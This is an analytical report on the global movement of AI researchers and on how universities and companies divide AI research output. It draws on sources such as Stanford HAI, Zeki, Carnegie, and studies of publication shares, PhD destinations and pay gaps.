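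The rise in returnees from 12 to 28 per cent also looks larger than the 10 per cent who left in the follow-up. The Economist's figure covers graduates of universities in every foreign country, including those who went home straight after their degrees, but only if they still publish at NeurIPS. A Chinese researcher who joins a secretive American company and stops publishing drops out of the count, which makes returning look more common than it is. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem in their follow-up by looking for all 100 people, including any who had stopped publishing.

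China is trying to bring more of its graduates back. The Qiming Plan, a recruitment scheme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Chinese companies also recruit abroad. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou ran booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego.

### The reported 89 per cent fall in moves to the United States

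Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The underlying data, however, measure net flow, the number of researchers moving in minus the number moving out. The data come from Zeki, the talent database that leaves out China.

American net flow, averaged over twelve months, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These averages almost certainly come from monthly head counts, because every country's 2025 value is a whole number of twelfths. Multiplying by twelve gives a net gain of about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. The table converts other countries' figures the same way.

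| Country | Monthly average, 2025 | Total over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.0 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | 5.2 | +62 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.1 | +37 |
| Spain | 2.6 | +31 |
| France | 0.1 | +1 |
| Germany | −2.4 | −29 |
| Canada | −7.1 | −85 |
| India | −16.9 | −203 |

Net flow does not show how many people arrived. A net gain of 312 could mean 400 arrivals and 88 departures, or 5,000 arrivals and 4,688 departures. Arrivals in the United States may have fallen by much less than 89 per cent if departures rose.

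The figures probably miss most moves from China, the largest source of leading researchers. The 2025 values for all 21 countries add up to a net gain of only four people. Gains and losses would nearly cancel like this if Zeki counted only moves among those countries. A graduate who went straight from Shanghai to a doctorate in California would then not count as an arrival.

Much of the fall seems to come from a single route, from India to the United States. Stanford HAI's charts run from −40 to 40 for every country except these two, with the American chart reaching up to 350 and the Indian one down to −350. No other country lost enough researchers to account for the American peak, so most of the researchers behind it probably came from India. By 2025 India's net loss had shrunk to about 17 a month.

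About two thirds of the fall from 2022 to 2025 also came before 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and visa rules changed. An 80 per cent drop in the last year implies a net flow of about 130 a month in 2024, already 60 per cent below the peak. The technology industry's layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are one possible cause of the earlier fall. The drop during 2025 may be partly an artefact, because Zeki is slow to register moves.

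The data do support the narrower finding that the United States gains far fewer researchers from the other 20 countries than it did in 2022. Even at its peak, the net gain was small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States. The net gain of 312 in 2025 equals about 0.14 per cent of that number.

### Countries that gain and lose researchers

The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures reflect decades of migration rather than moves made in 2025, so someone who left Beijing for California in 1998 still counts towards the American gain. About 34 per cent of Carnegie's 10,280 authors worked in the United States and 13 per cent had started there, a difference of some 2,180 people, nearly equal to the reported gain. The same calculation for China gives a loss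 of about 1,690.

The study also gives a retention rate, the share of researchers with a first degree from a place who now work there. It is 89 per cent for the United States, 77 per cent for South Korea, 69 per cent for China and 60 per cent for Europe. Combining these rates with the other shares shows that about two thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere, compared with roughly 3 per cent in China.

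China has tried to change this with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, both introduced in the past two years, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Still, for every researcher of American origin in China, 30 of Chinese origin work in the United States. Carnegie puts the ratio for 2022 at 46 to one. If that ratio comes from MacroPolo's 867 authors, it is based on about three Americans in China, so the change since then could be due to chance.

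Europe has long lost leading researchers, but arrivals and departures have recently been closer to balance. In 2019, 17 per cent of NeurIPS authors had taken their first degree in Europe, and 10 per cent worked there. Carnegie finds that Europe was a slightly more attractive place to work in 2025 than in 2022, although four in ten of its graduates at the conference work outside Europe. In Zeki's broader data, the ten European countries together had a net gain of about 50 people in 2025. Britain accounts for all of that gain, as the other nine together had a net loss of about 11. Carnegie treats someone who moves from Munich to Zurich as staying in Europe, while Zeki counts the move as a loss for Germany and a gain for Switzerland.

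Canada gained many researchers around 2020, but in 2025 it had the second-largest net loss in Zeki's data, after India. The net loss was 85 people, about 0.3 per cent of Canada's AI authors and inventors, which is too few to change its position in a single year.

For years, most of India's leading researchers have moved abroad. According to MacroPolo, nearly all the Indian-educated authors at NeurIPS 2019 had left, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India. Carnegie found that the share of Indian researchers working in the United States had fallen by 2025, so India may be keeping more of its graduates. But Carnegie also found that India's share of leading researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian university is among Carnegie's leading institutions.

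Leading researchers in general moved less after 2019. MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of the authors at NeurIPS 2022 worked outside their country of origin, down from 55 per cent three years earlier. Part of this decline comes from the growing number of Chinese authors, most of whom now stay in China, which can lower the overall share even if researchers from other countries move as much as before.

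### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that a frontier company can rely mainly on people trained at home. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a research catalogue, to trace the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had an American affiliation at some point, including 31 who had spent just one year in the United States.

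Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only Chinese affiliations, almost the same share as before. Eighty had an American affiliation, and as a group they were the most cited.

The career histories in the 2025 study include some unlikely American institutions, among them a fuel-cell manufacturer, a cancer centre, a children's hospital and a charity for infants and toddlers. OpenAlex probably merged the records of different people whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. Such errors add foreign affiliations to people who never left China, so the true share of home-trained staff may be higher than 55 per cent. The data also err in the other direction, because someone who took a master's degree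 abroad but published nothing there would look entirely Chinese-trained. The Economist checked the degrees of a smaller group, the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model, and found that none held a degree from outside China.

The sample also includes people who are not researchers. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 197 authors, including 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

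The study is a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers return from the United States. The update reports that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and describes American institutions as training people who then leave. But the sample includes only people who wrote papers for a company in China, almost all of whom work there, so it could not include Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is much better evidence, because they chose their 100 people before anyone knew who would leave.

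### Visa rules and fees in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the United States has made nearly every step from foreign student to American researcher harder. In September 2025, President Trump signed an order overhauling the H-1B programme, the main visa for skilled workers (Bove, 2026, *Fortune*). In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that limits foreign students to four years unless the government approves a longer stay. Many computer science doctorates take longer. A judge has temporarily blocked the rule (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*).

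The department has also proposed that universities pay $70,000 for each graduate who takes part in optional practical training. This programme lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one year after their degree, or three years if the degree is in science or technology. Many use it to start a job while they seek a longer-term visa.

Hollingsworth reports that an Institute of International Education survey of more than 800 American institutions found 9 per cent fewer international students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and 15 per cent fewer new ones. Participation in practical training fell by 6 per cent, even though the fee is still only a proposal. Graduate enrolment fell by 15 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IIE Snapshot Finds International Student Numbers Down 9% at Responding U.S. Colleges* (2026).

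Visa policy explains part of this decline. In the same survey, 88 per cent of institutions blamed the visa application process and 70 per cent travel restrictions. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) found that 82.6 per cent of institutions had admitted students who faced longer visa processing. These are the views of university administrators, who oppose the restrictions and lose income when students stay away, but who also deal with the applicants directly.

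A shortage of money is another cause. The government cut research funding heavily in 2025, and universities made fewer offers of admission to foreign applicants for 2026. In the Council's survey, 43 per cent of institutions said applicants had declined offers because of funding difficulties. Some universities withdrew offers for political reasons. According to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew more than 100 graduate offers, most of them to Chinese students, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

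None of these surveys separates AI from other subjects. The Council found that applications and offers fell more for master's programmes than for doctorates, which train most research scientists. The 15 per cent fall in graduate enrolment may therefore overstate the loss of future AI researchers. Figures for physics doctorates are a closer comparison. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that first-year enrolment in physics and astronomy doctorates fell by more than in any year of the past two decades except 2020. More than 40 per cent of those programmes had fewer foreign applicants and also made them fewer offers.

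The reasons so many Chinese researchers already work in China predate the new rules. By The Economist's count, the share who stayed rose by about 25 points between 2019 and 2022 and by 10 points between 2022 and 2025. The larger rise coincided with the pandemic, when China and the United States both restricted travel, and with a 2020 American order barring some Chinese graduate students. Chinese companies and universities were also catching up in AI research then, which gave graduates a better reason to stay. The conference figures don't show how much each of these contributed. A doctorate takes about five years, so most students who decided against the United States in 2026 would not have joined its companies and faculties until around 2031.

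## What universities and companies each produce

Universities write more than half of the AI papers in the United States, China and Europe, while companies build more than 90% of the world's notable models. The common claim that industry dominates AI therefore holds for models but not for papers. Companies' share of papers at the main conferences grew until about 2020 and has fallen since.

### Models, papers and citations

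Companies working alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6 per cent), according to Stanford HAI. Universities alone built one, and companies and universities built five together. The remaining two came from other kinds of organisation or partnership.

Universities that still work on such models mostly do so with partners, and only one model on the 2025 list came from universities alone. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the models and the University of Illinois to three. Universities have a better record over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, when Stanford and Tsinghua each contributed to 26 notable models, twice as many as Anthropic, now a leading frontier company. Google contributed to 191.

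The list probably understates what universities do. A model can qualify by setting a performance record, which is much easier with a company's computing power. A small university model that demonstrates a new idea may go unnoticed until other researchers have cited it for years. But even a generous correction would leave companies far ahead.

Universities produced 68.1 per cent of the 2024 AI publications with a known sector, government institutions 12.4 per cent, companies 11.5 per cent and nonprofits 4.6 per cent. These shares and a small remainder add up to 100 per cent, so a joint paper cannot count in full for both a university and a company.

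Industry's share is much higher in counts that include any paper with at least one company author. Of the 2025 arXiv preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, 35 per cent had a company author. Stanford HAI's sample also differs in that it includes many journal articles that apply AI to other subjects, where companies have less reason to publish.

Companies publish more in the areas closest to their products. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It attributes 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425, or 23 per cent of the total, to 163 companies. The averages are similar, at 7.9 papers per academic institution and 8.7 per company. But Google and Microsoft each published more than any university, so many other companies must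 have published very little.

| Output | Universities | Companies | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% | no separate figure |
| AI preprints on arXiv, 2025 | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Papers on foundation models | 74% | 22% | no separate figure |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1.1% | 91.6% | 5.3% |

Stanford HAI also credits companies with fewer of the 100 most-cited papers: 17 for 2021, 19 for 2022 and six for 2024. The six are almost certainly papers that companies wrote alone, because Google contributed to seven of the 100 that year. The fall is therefore in company-only papers.

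*Who is leading in AI?* cites a 2022 estimate that articles involving companies receive, on average, about twice as many citations as others. Companies can have this higher average and still write fewer of the most-cited papers. The average also doesn't show that companies do better research, since a well-known company name, popular software or a large publicity budget can attract citations too.

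### The case that industry dominates

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made the best-known argument that companies dominate AI research in the journal *Science* in 2023. They argue that companies increasingly control computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists as the field's three key ingredients. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* sets out their main results.

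| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, for example by how many photographs each labels correctly. The study used 20 benchmarks for tasks such as image recognition, translation and robotics.

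In the years before 2010, when an ordinary laboratory could afford the computers, universities built most of the leading models. In 2010, companies built about one in nine of the largest models. Deep learning changed this because its results improve with more data and larger models. By 2021, company models for image recognition were on average 29 times larger than university ones. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, roughly as much as American federal agencies spent on AI in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

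The evidence of a shift towards companies is much stronger for models than for papers. The company share of the largest models rose by 85 percentage points in 11 years, while the share of papers with a company author rose by 16 points in 20 years. In 2020, 62 per cent of the conference papers still had no company author. The data on papers end that year, when the company share was at or near its highest point.

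In the benchmark figure, a model that a company and a university built together counts as a company lead, though it could equally count as a university lead. Model size, the other measure, largely reflects spending. These caveats don't undermine the finding that universities can rarely build the best-performing models by themselves, which the 2025 figures for notable models confirm.

Brookings argues that AI lacks the division of labour found in many sciences, where universities do the basic research and companies apply it. Its main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers developed it in 2017 as basic research, and companies put it to use almost immediately. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the methods, tools, datasets and wording in university and company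 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They found that the two sectors' papers had become more alike, particularly after a change in technology. If both sectors work on the same problems, the one with the larger models has an advantage in basic research as well.

### Company papers since 2021

The share of conference papers with a company author has fallen since the study in *Science*. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, published between 2014 and 2024. They recorded, among other things, whether any author worked for a company. Among the 92 per cent of papers that reported experiments, the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, but it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

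Yamauchi and Katsurai found a similar pattern at AAAI and IJCAI using a different method. The share of joint papers was steady until 2017, rose to a peak around 2020 or 2021, and fell in 2022 and 2023. Both studies cover these two conferences, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that a classification error caused the decline.

The fall is much less clear outside these conferences. Going by Maganur and Kejriwal's counts, 38 per cent of arXiv preprints had a company author in 2021 and 35 per cent did in 2025, excluding papers they could not classify. Dividing the unclassified papers in line with the yearly samples they checked by hand gives about 35 per cent in 2021 and 36 per cent in 2025, so the company share on arXiv has probably changed little.

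Research on language processing is a further exception. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* found a company author on 27.65 per cent of papers overall, but on less than a quarter from 2002 to 2018. The number of company papers has grown sharply since 2016 at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, where more than a third of papers had a company author. Some company researchers may have moved from general AI conferences to language ones as language models became their employers' main product.

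*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) relies on earlier studies to report significant growth in papers by companies, alone or with universities. That was a fair description of the late 2010s, but it no longer fits the main machine-learning conferences.

### Who leads the joint papers

Companies publish most of their research with universities. Joint work makes up 74 per cent of the classified arXiv papers from 2025 that have a company author, about 87 per cent of such papers at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, and about 90 per cent of those in the language-processing data. Papers by companies alone make up under 3 per cent of all language-processing papers and little more than 1 per cent of all papers at AAAI and IJCAI.

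About 80 per cent of the joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI have a first author from a university. The share rose from 50 per cent in 2010 to a peak in 2012 and has stayed near 80 per cent since. Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that universities lead most of the collaborations.

The first author of a paper probably did most of the work, but someone else may have chosen the topic. The first author is often a doctoral student, who may have done the project as an intern at a company, using its data and computers and under its supervision. If the student lists only the university, the paper counts as university-led. A company can therefore strongly influence a paper even when its own employees appear only in the middle or at the end of the author list.

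The 80 per cent figure also comes from two conferences where Chinese institutions are unusually prominent. Eight of the ten universities with the most joint papers are in China, led by Zhejiang University with 321 and Tsinghua with 303. The other two are Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon in the United States. Among companies, Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing has 612 joint papers, Alibaba has 544 and Google has 57. Google publishes more papers on foundation models than almost any other institution, so its low count here suggests that it prefers other conferences. Its joint papers at those conferences may have a different balance of first authors.

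Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differ in content from papers with no company involved. They trained a language model to tell the two apart from their abstracts. It was right 61 per cent of the time on a balanced sample, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Abstracts leave out much of a paper, including how much computing power the experiments took, so this is only weak evidence that the research is similar.

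Even so, people in the two sectors write together less often than they would by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal compare the actual share of joint papers with the share expected if authors teamed up at random. If every author works for either a university or a company, with shares *u* and *c*, a paper with *k* randomly matched authors will include both sectors with probability 1 − *u*^*k* − *c*^*k*. For example, if 80 per cent of authors were at universities and every paper had four authors, 59 per cent of papers would be joint (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴).

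The actual share was well below the share expected at random in all the main subfields. But most people write with colleagues from their own institution, so even two universities in the same city would probably fall below it.

### Why the company share fell

Universities could have reduced the company share just by publishing more. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have published more every year and still lost share. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of company papers has declined, but their evidence is a percentage. NeurIPS accepted nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the company share there would have had to fall by almost three quarters before the number of company papers fell.

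The arXiv figures fit this explanation well. Among classified papers, the number with a company author rose from 3,257 in 2021 to 10,035 in 2025, a factor of 3.1, while the number from universities alone grew slightly faster, by a factor of 3.5.

AAAI and IJCAI both published fewer papers after their peaks, and joint university-company papers fell in number as well as share, so growth in total papers does not explain the decline. Much of it may come from Alibaba, whose joint papers fell from 137 in 2021 to 61 in 2023. Microsoft Research Asia's rose from 79 to 101 over the same period.

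Some companies have also made it harder for their researchers to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting, and The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use today.

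According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides Google DeepMind reportedly slows research publications to sharpen competitive edge*, DeepMind responded that the rules spare researchers from spending time on work they won't be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a company can keep publishing hundreds of papers while holding back the few that would help its competitors most. Holding those back would barely change its paper count.

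Meta made a similar change in 2025. The Information reported that FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, had to put its work through an additional review before publication. Six people familiar with the matter said some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom to share research. Yann LeCun, a co-founder of FAIR, told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist, and he left Meta at the end of the year. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*.

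Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two employees leaving, including the economist Tom Cunningham in September 2025. OpenAI says it has only widened the scope of its economics team. Economists rarely publish at machine-learning conferences, so this dispute has little bearing on the conference figures, but it is relevant to whether company employees can speak freely about risk.

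These restrictions cannot explain why the company share started to fall. The decline was already visible in 2022, and the conference data end in 2023 and 2024, before any of the reports appeared. DeepMind may have tightened its rules some time before the newspaper found out, which could have deepened the decline. The policies at Meta and OpenAI came too late to affect the figures.

Coakley and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that companies were already selective about what they published. They suggest that what companies still submit to conferences may be essentially academic research, or work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. Before 2018, company papers tended to document their code, data and experiments less fully than university papers, but since then they have tended to document them more fully. Selective publishing could explain this change, but so could company researchers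 adopting the habits of their university colleagues.

Companies may also have moved researchers from writing papers to building products. According to The Information, Meta pushed FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit but spared the new TBD Lab, where many of its highly paid recent recruits work. FAIR was among the groups that lost staff, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. A former DeepMind researcher described a similar change there, saying the company now "cares more about product" and less about publishing results for the public good. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes the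 remark from the Financial Times.

Alibaba's record fits this explanation too. Its joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 it released 11 notable models, more than any company except OpenAI and Google. But nobody has counted how many researchers moved from writing papers to building models, and Alibaba's staff may have submitted their papers to other conferences.

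The timing also counts against this explanation. Companies began racing to sell chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the joint share at AAAI and IJCAI had already dropped at that year's conferences, whose papers were written months earlier. The shift to products probably kept the company share down after 2022 but did not start the fall. For the field as a whole, the growth in university papers is the best-supported explanation because it is the only one backed by direct counts.

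### The United States, China and Europe

Companies produce a larger share of AI publications in the United States than in China or Europe. Stanford HAI credits them with 24.5 per cent of American AI publications in 2024, 18.0 per cent of Chinese ones and no more than about 17 per cent of European ones. Universities produce 51 per cent of publications in the United States and 55 per cent in both China and Europe.

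These regional figures don't fit well with the worldwide company share of 11.5 per cent. The United States, China and Europe together account for about three fifths of the publications with a known country. If companies write between 17 and 25 per cent of the papers there, they would have to write almost none elsewhere for the total to be 11.5 per cent. That is hard to believe, because the remaining countries include Japan, South Korea and Canada. Stanford HAI probably counted joint papers differently in the two charts, so it is safer to compare the regional shares with each other than with the world total.

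Government institutions produce 25.1 per cent of China's AI publications, compared with at most about 17 per cent in Europe and 13 per cent in the United States. Much of this government output probably comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with many institutes, which contributed to five of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Its staff do much the same work as university researchers, and Yamauchi and Katsurai count it as academic. Under their rule, government and university work together would make up about 80 per cent of Chinese publications. Most Chinese universities are also state-owned, so the division between the two sectors is largely administrative.

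The division between Chinese and American companies is also less clear than it appears in the figures. Microsoft Research Asia has more joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI than any other company laboratory, and it works closely with Tsinghua and Peking universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai count it as Chinese because of its location. If they counted by headquarters, it would be American and Alibaba would be the leading Chinese company.

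Companies build most of the notable models in both the United States and China, but Chinese universities take part more often than American ones. Three of the four universities in Stanford HAI's ranking of organisations for 2025 are in mainland China or Hong Kong. Tsinghua contributed to as many notable models that year as DeepSeek did.

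## Why researchers leave universities for companies, and who returns

Companies hire about two thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. They also recruit university researchers, most of them young. At the top of the pay scale, American companies pay about five times as much as universities. Large companies also have computing power and data that universities lack. Most researchers who leave do not come back, although some keep a university post while working for a company.

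### First jobs of new PhDs

Every year, the Computing Research Association asks computing departments in the United States and Canada where their new PhDs went. Stanford HAI charts the answers for AI graduates. The percentages in the table leave out the few who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Company share | University share |
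|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% | 47% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 66% | 31% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 8 | 63% | 32% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% | 31% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 68% | 31% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 33% |

Of all 2024 graduates, including those the table leaves out, 62.75 per cent went to companies and 31.59 per cent to universities.

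In the web edition of the same report, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a chart shows that the share of graduates going to industry fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2024, although a headline says it "has stayed flat" since 2022. The number going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, but the number of graduates in the three sectors rose from 362 to 442.

The headline also attributes all of the growth to universities, but they hired 66 of the 80 additional graduates, while companies hired eight and government six. The chapter's text contains the opposite confusion, describing universities' share as nearly doubling when it rose by half. The number of graduates they hired nearly doubled, from 79 to 145.

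In *AI in Academia*, a summary of the chapter, Boston compares the companies' share of all graduates in 2024, 62.75 per cent, with their share of graduates in the three sectors in 2022, 77 per cent. Using different bases makes the decline in the companies' share look slightly larger.

The 2022 peak was unusual. The company share jumped from 48 per cent in 2011 to 66 per cent in 2012, then ranged from 56 to 72 per cent until 2021. In 2024 it was 65 per cent, the same as in 2017. Boston suggests that universities may be regaining some of their appeal, but weak company hiring could also explain the figures. After the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, some graduates who wanted a company job may have taken a temporary research post at a university instead.

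In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tracked the careers of about 150,000 researchers by matching authors at 89 computer science conferences with online professional profiles. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhDs working at universities three years after graduation fell from about 61 to 47 per cent. The share at six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 per cent. These figures cover all of computer science in many countries, which may be why the university share is higher than in the North American survey of AI graduates.

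### Who leaves

The best evidence on researchers who leave universities comes from American payroll records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, links researchers' publications to employment data at the US Census Bureau and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or college, including hospitals.

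The share of academic researchers who leave universities each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. Some of those counted as leaving are doctoral students who graduated and joined a company such as Google, because students who have published a paper and draw a university wage count as academics.

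Young researchers increasingly chose large, established companies. After 2017, their yearly rate of moving to companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Researchers over 45 seldom went to information companies and more often joined health care organisations.

Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16 to 29 per cent at universities, but only from 19 to 23 per cent in industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found a possible reason in the refereeing records of ICLR, which publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and job histories. Luck plays a large part in borderline decisions, so differences in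 the two groups' later careers probably come from acceptance itself.

Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six large companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, an accepted paper made men more likely to join one of the companies and women more likely to get a tenure-track university job, which can become permanent. The experiment does not show whether the women preferred universities or the companies made them fewer offers.

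Far fewer professors leave than students and junior researchers. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had taken a company job or founded a start-up. They found 211 who did so between 2004 and 2018, with one in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Companies hired 149 of them, including 22 at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, 16 at Amazon and 12 at Microsoft. The other 62 founded start-ups. The true total is probably higher, because when Gofman and Jin checked four universities, their search had found only about 71 per cent of the AI professors there.

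The professors who left were increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, those leaving accounted for about 5 per cent of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19 per cent in 2018. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues also found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies. In a follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and others found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions are the most likely to leave.

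Famous departures can make universities' loss of AI researchers to companies look larger than it is. In 2015, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, with doubled salaries and large bonuses. Inside Higher Ed contrasts this case with a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Center concluded that AI experts were still interested in academic careers, and blamed the shortage of AI professors on universities for not hiring fast enough to meet student demand. A university can both lose its best-known professors and be slow to create new posts.

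### The pay gap

Akcigit and colleagues had data on actual earnings, while much of the earlier research relied on surveys or publication records. The table gives annual amounts in 2015 dollars.

| Group | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top 1 per cent, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| Threshold for the top 1 per cent, 2021 | $1,940,000 | $392,000 |
| Average for men, 2001–2010 | $120,000 | $99,000 |
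| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| Average for women, 2001–2010 | $88,000 | $79,000 |
| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |

The gap between industry and university pay for the highest-paid AI researchers grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. For the highest-paid scientists in all fields, it grew by only 75 per cent. The industry figures include stock options that employees have exercised but not those they still hold, so the real gap is probably wider.

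Most researchers face a much smaller pay gap. The averages exaggerate even that gap, because the academic figures include a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers. Comparing people who changed jobs is a better guide. AI researchers who moved from a university to industry ended up earning 63 per cent more than those who moved between universities. For all scientists, the difference was 23 per cent.

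These records end in 2021, before ChatGPT set off new competition for staff. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. He had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is weak evidence of what an ordinary professor could earn. A news report that Parekh quotes in the newsletter post *AI* puts Harvard's doctoral stipend at $4,205 a month, or about $50,000 a year, while pay at AI companies can start at $1 million.

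### Computing power, data and grants

Pay alone does not explain well when young researchers moved to large companies. Top industry salaries began rising sharply in the early 2010s, around when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The moves accelerated only after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, a design that improves with more data and computing power, which large companies had and universities did not. However, Akcigit and colleagues show only that the dates coincide, and because the companies with the most computers also tend to pay the most, their data cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of pay.

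Companies already had much more computing power than universities before the transformer. In the early 2010s, Google trained neural networks on clusters of about 16,000 processors, and company models have since grown far larger than university ones. A professor who wants to study how the largest models behave during training may have to join a company, regardless of the salary.

Access to data can attract researchers who don't train models. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* describes three economists who recently joined AI companies, Alexander Imas at Google and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic. The attractions it lists include access to coveted data and immense computing resources, better pay, possible stock options, and the chance to work on what companies present as the world's most urgent problem.

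Company researchers also avoid much of the grant writing that university researchers do to fund students and equipment. This is a plausible reason to leave, but payroll records cannot show how much it matters. Even asking researchers might not show which reason was decisive, because those who dislike applying for grants would probably also welcome higher pay and more computers.

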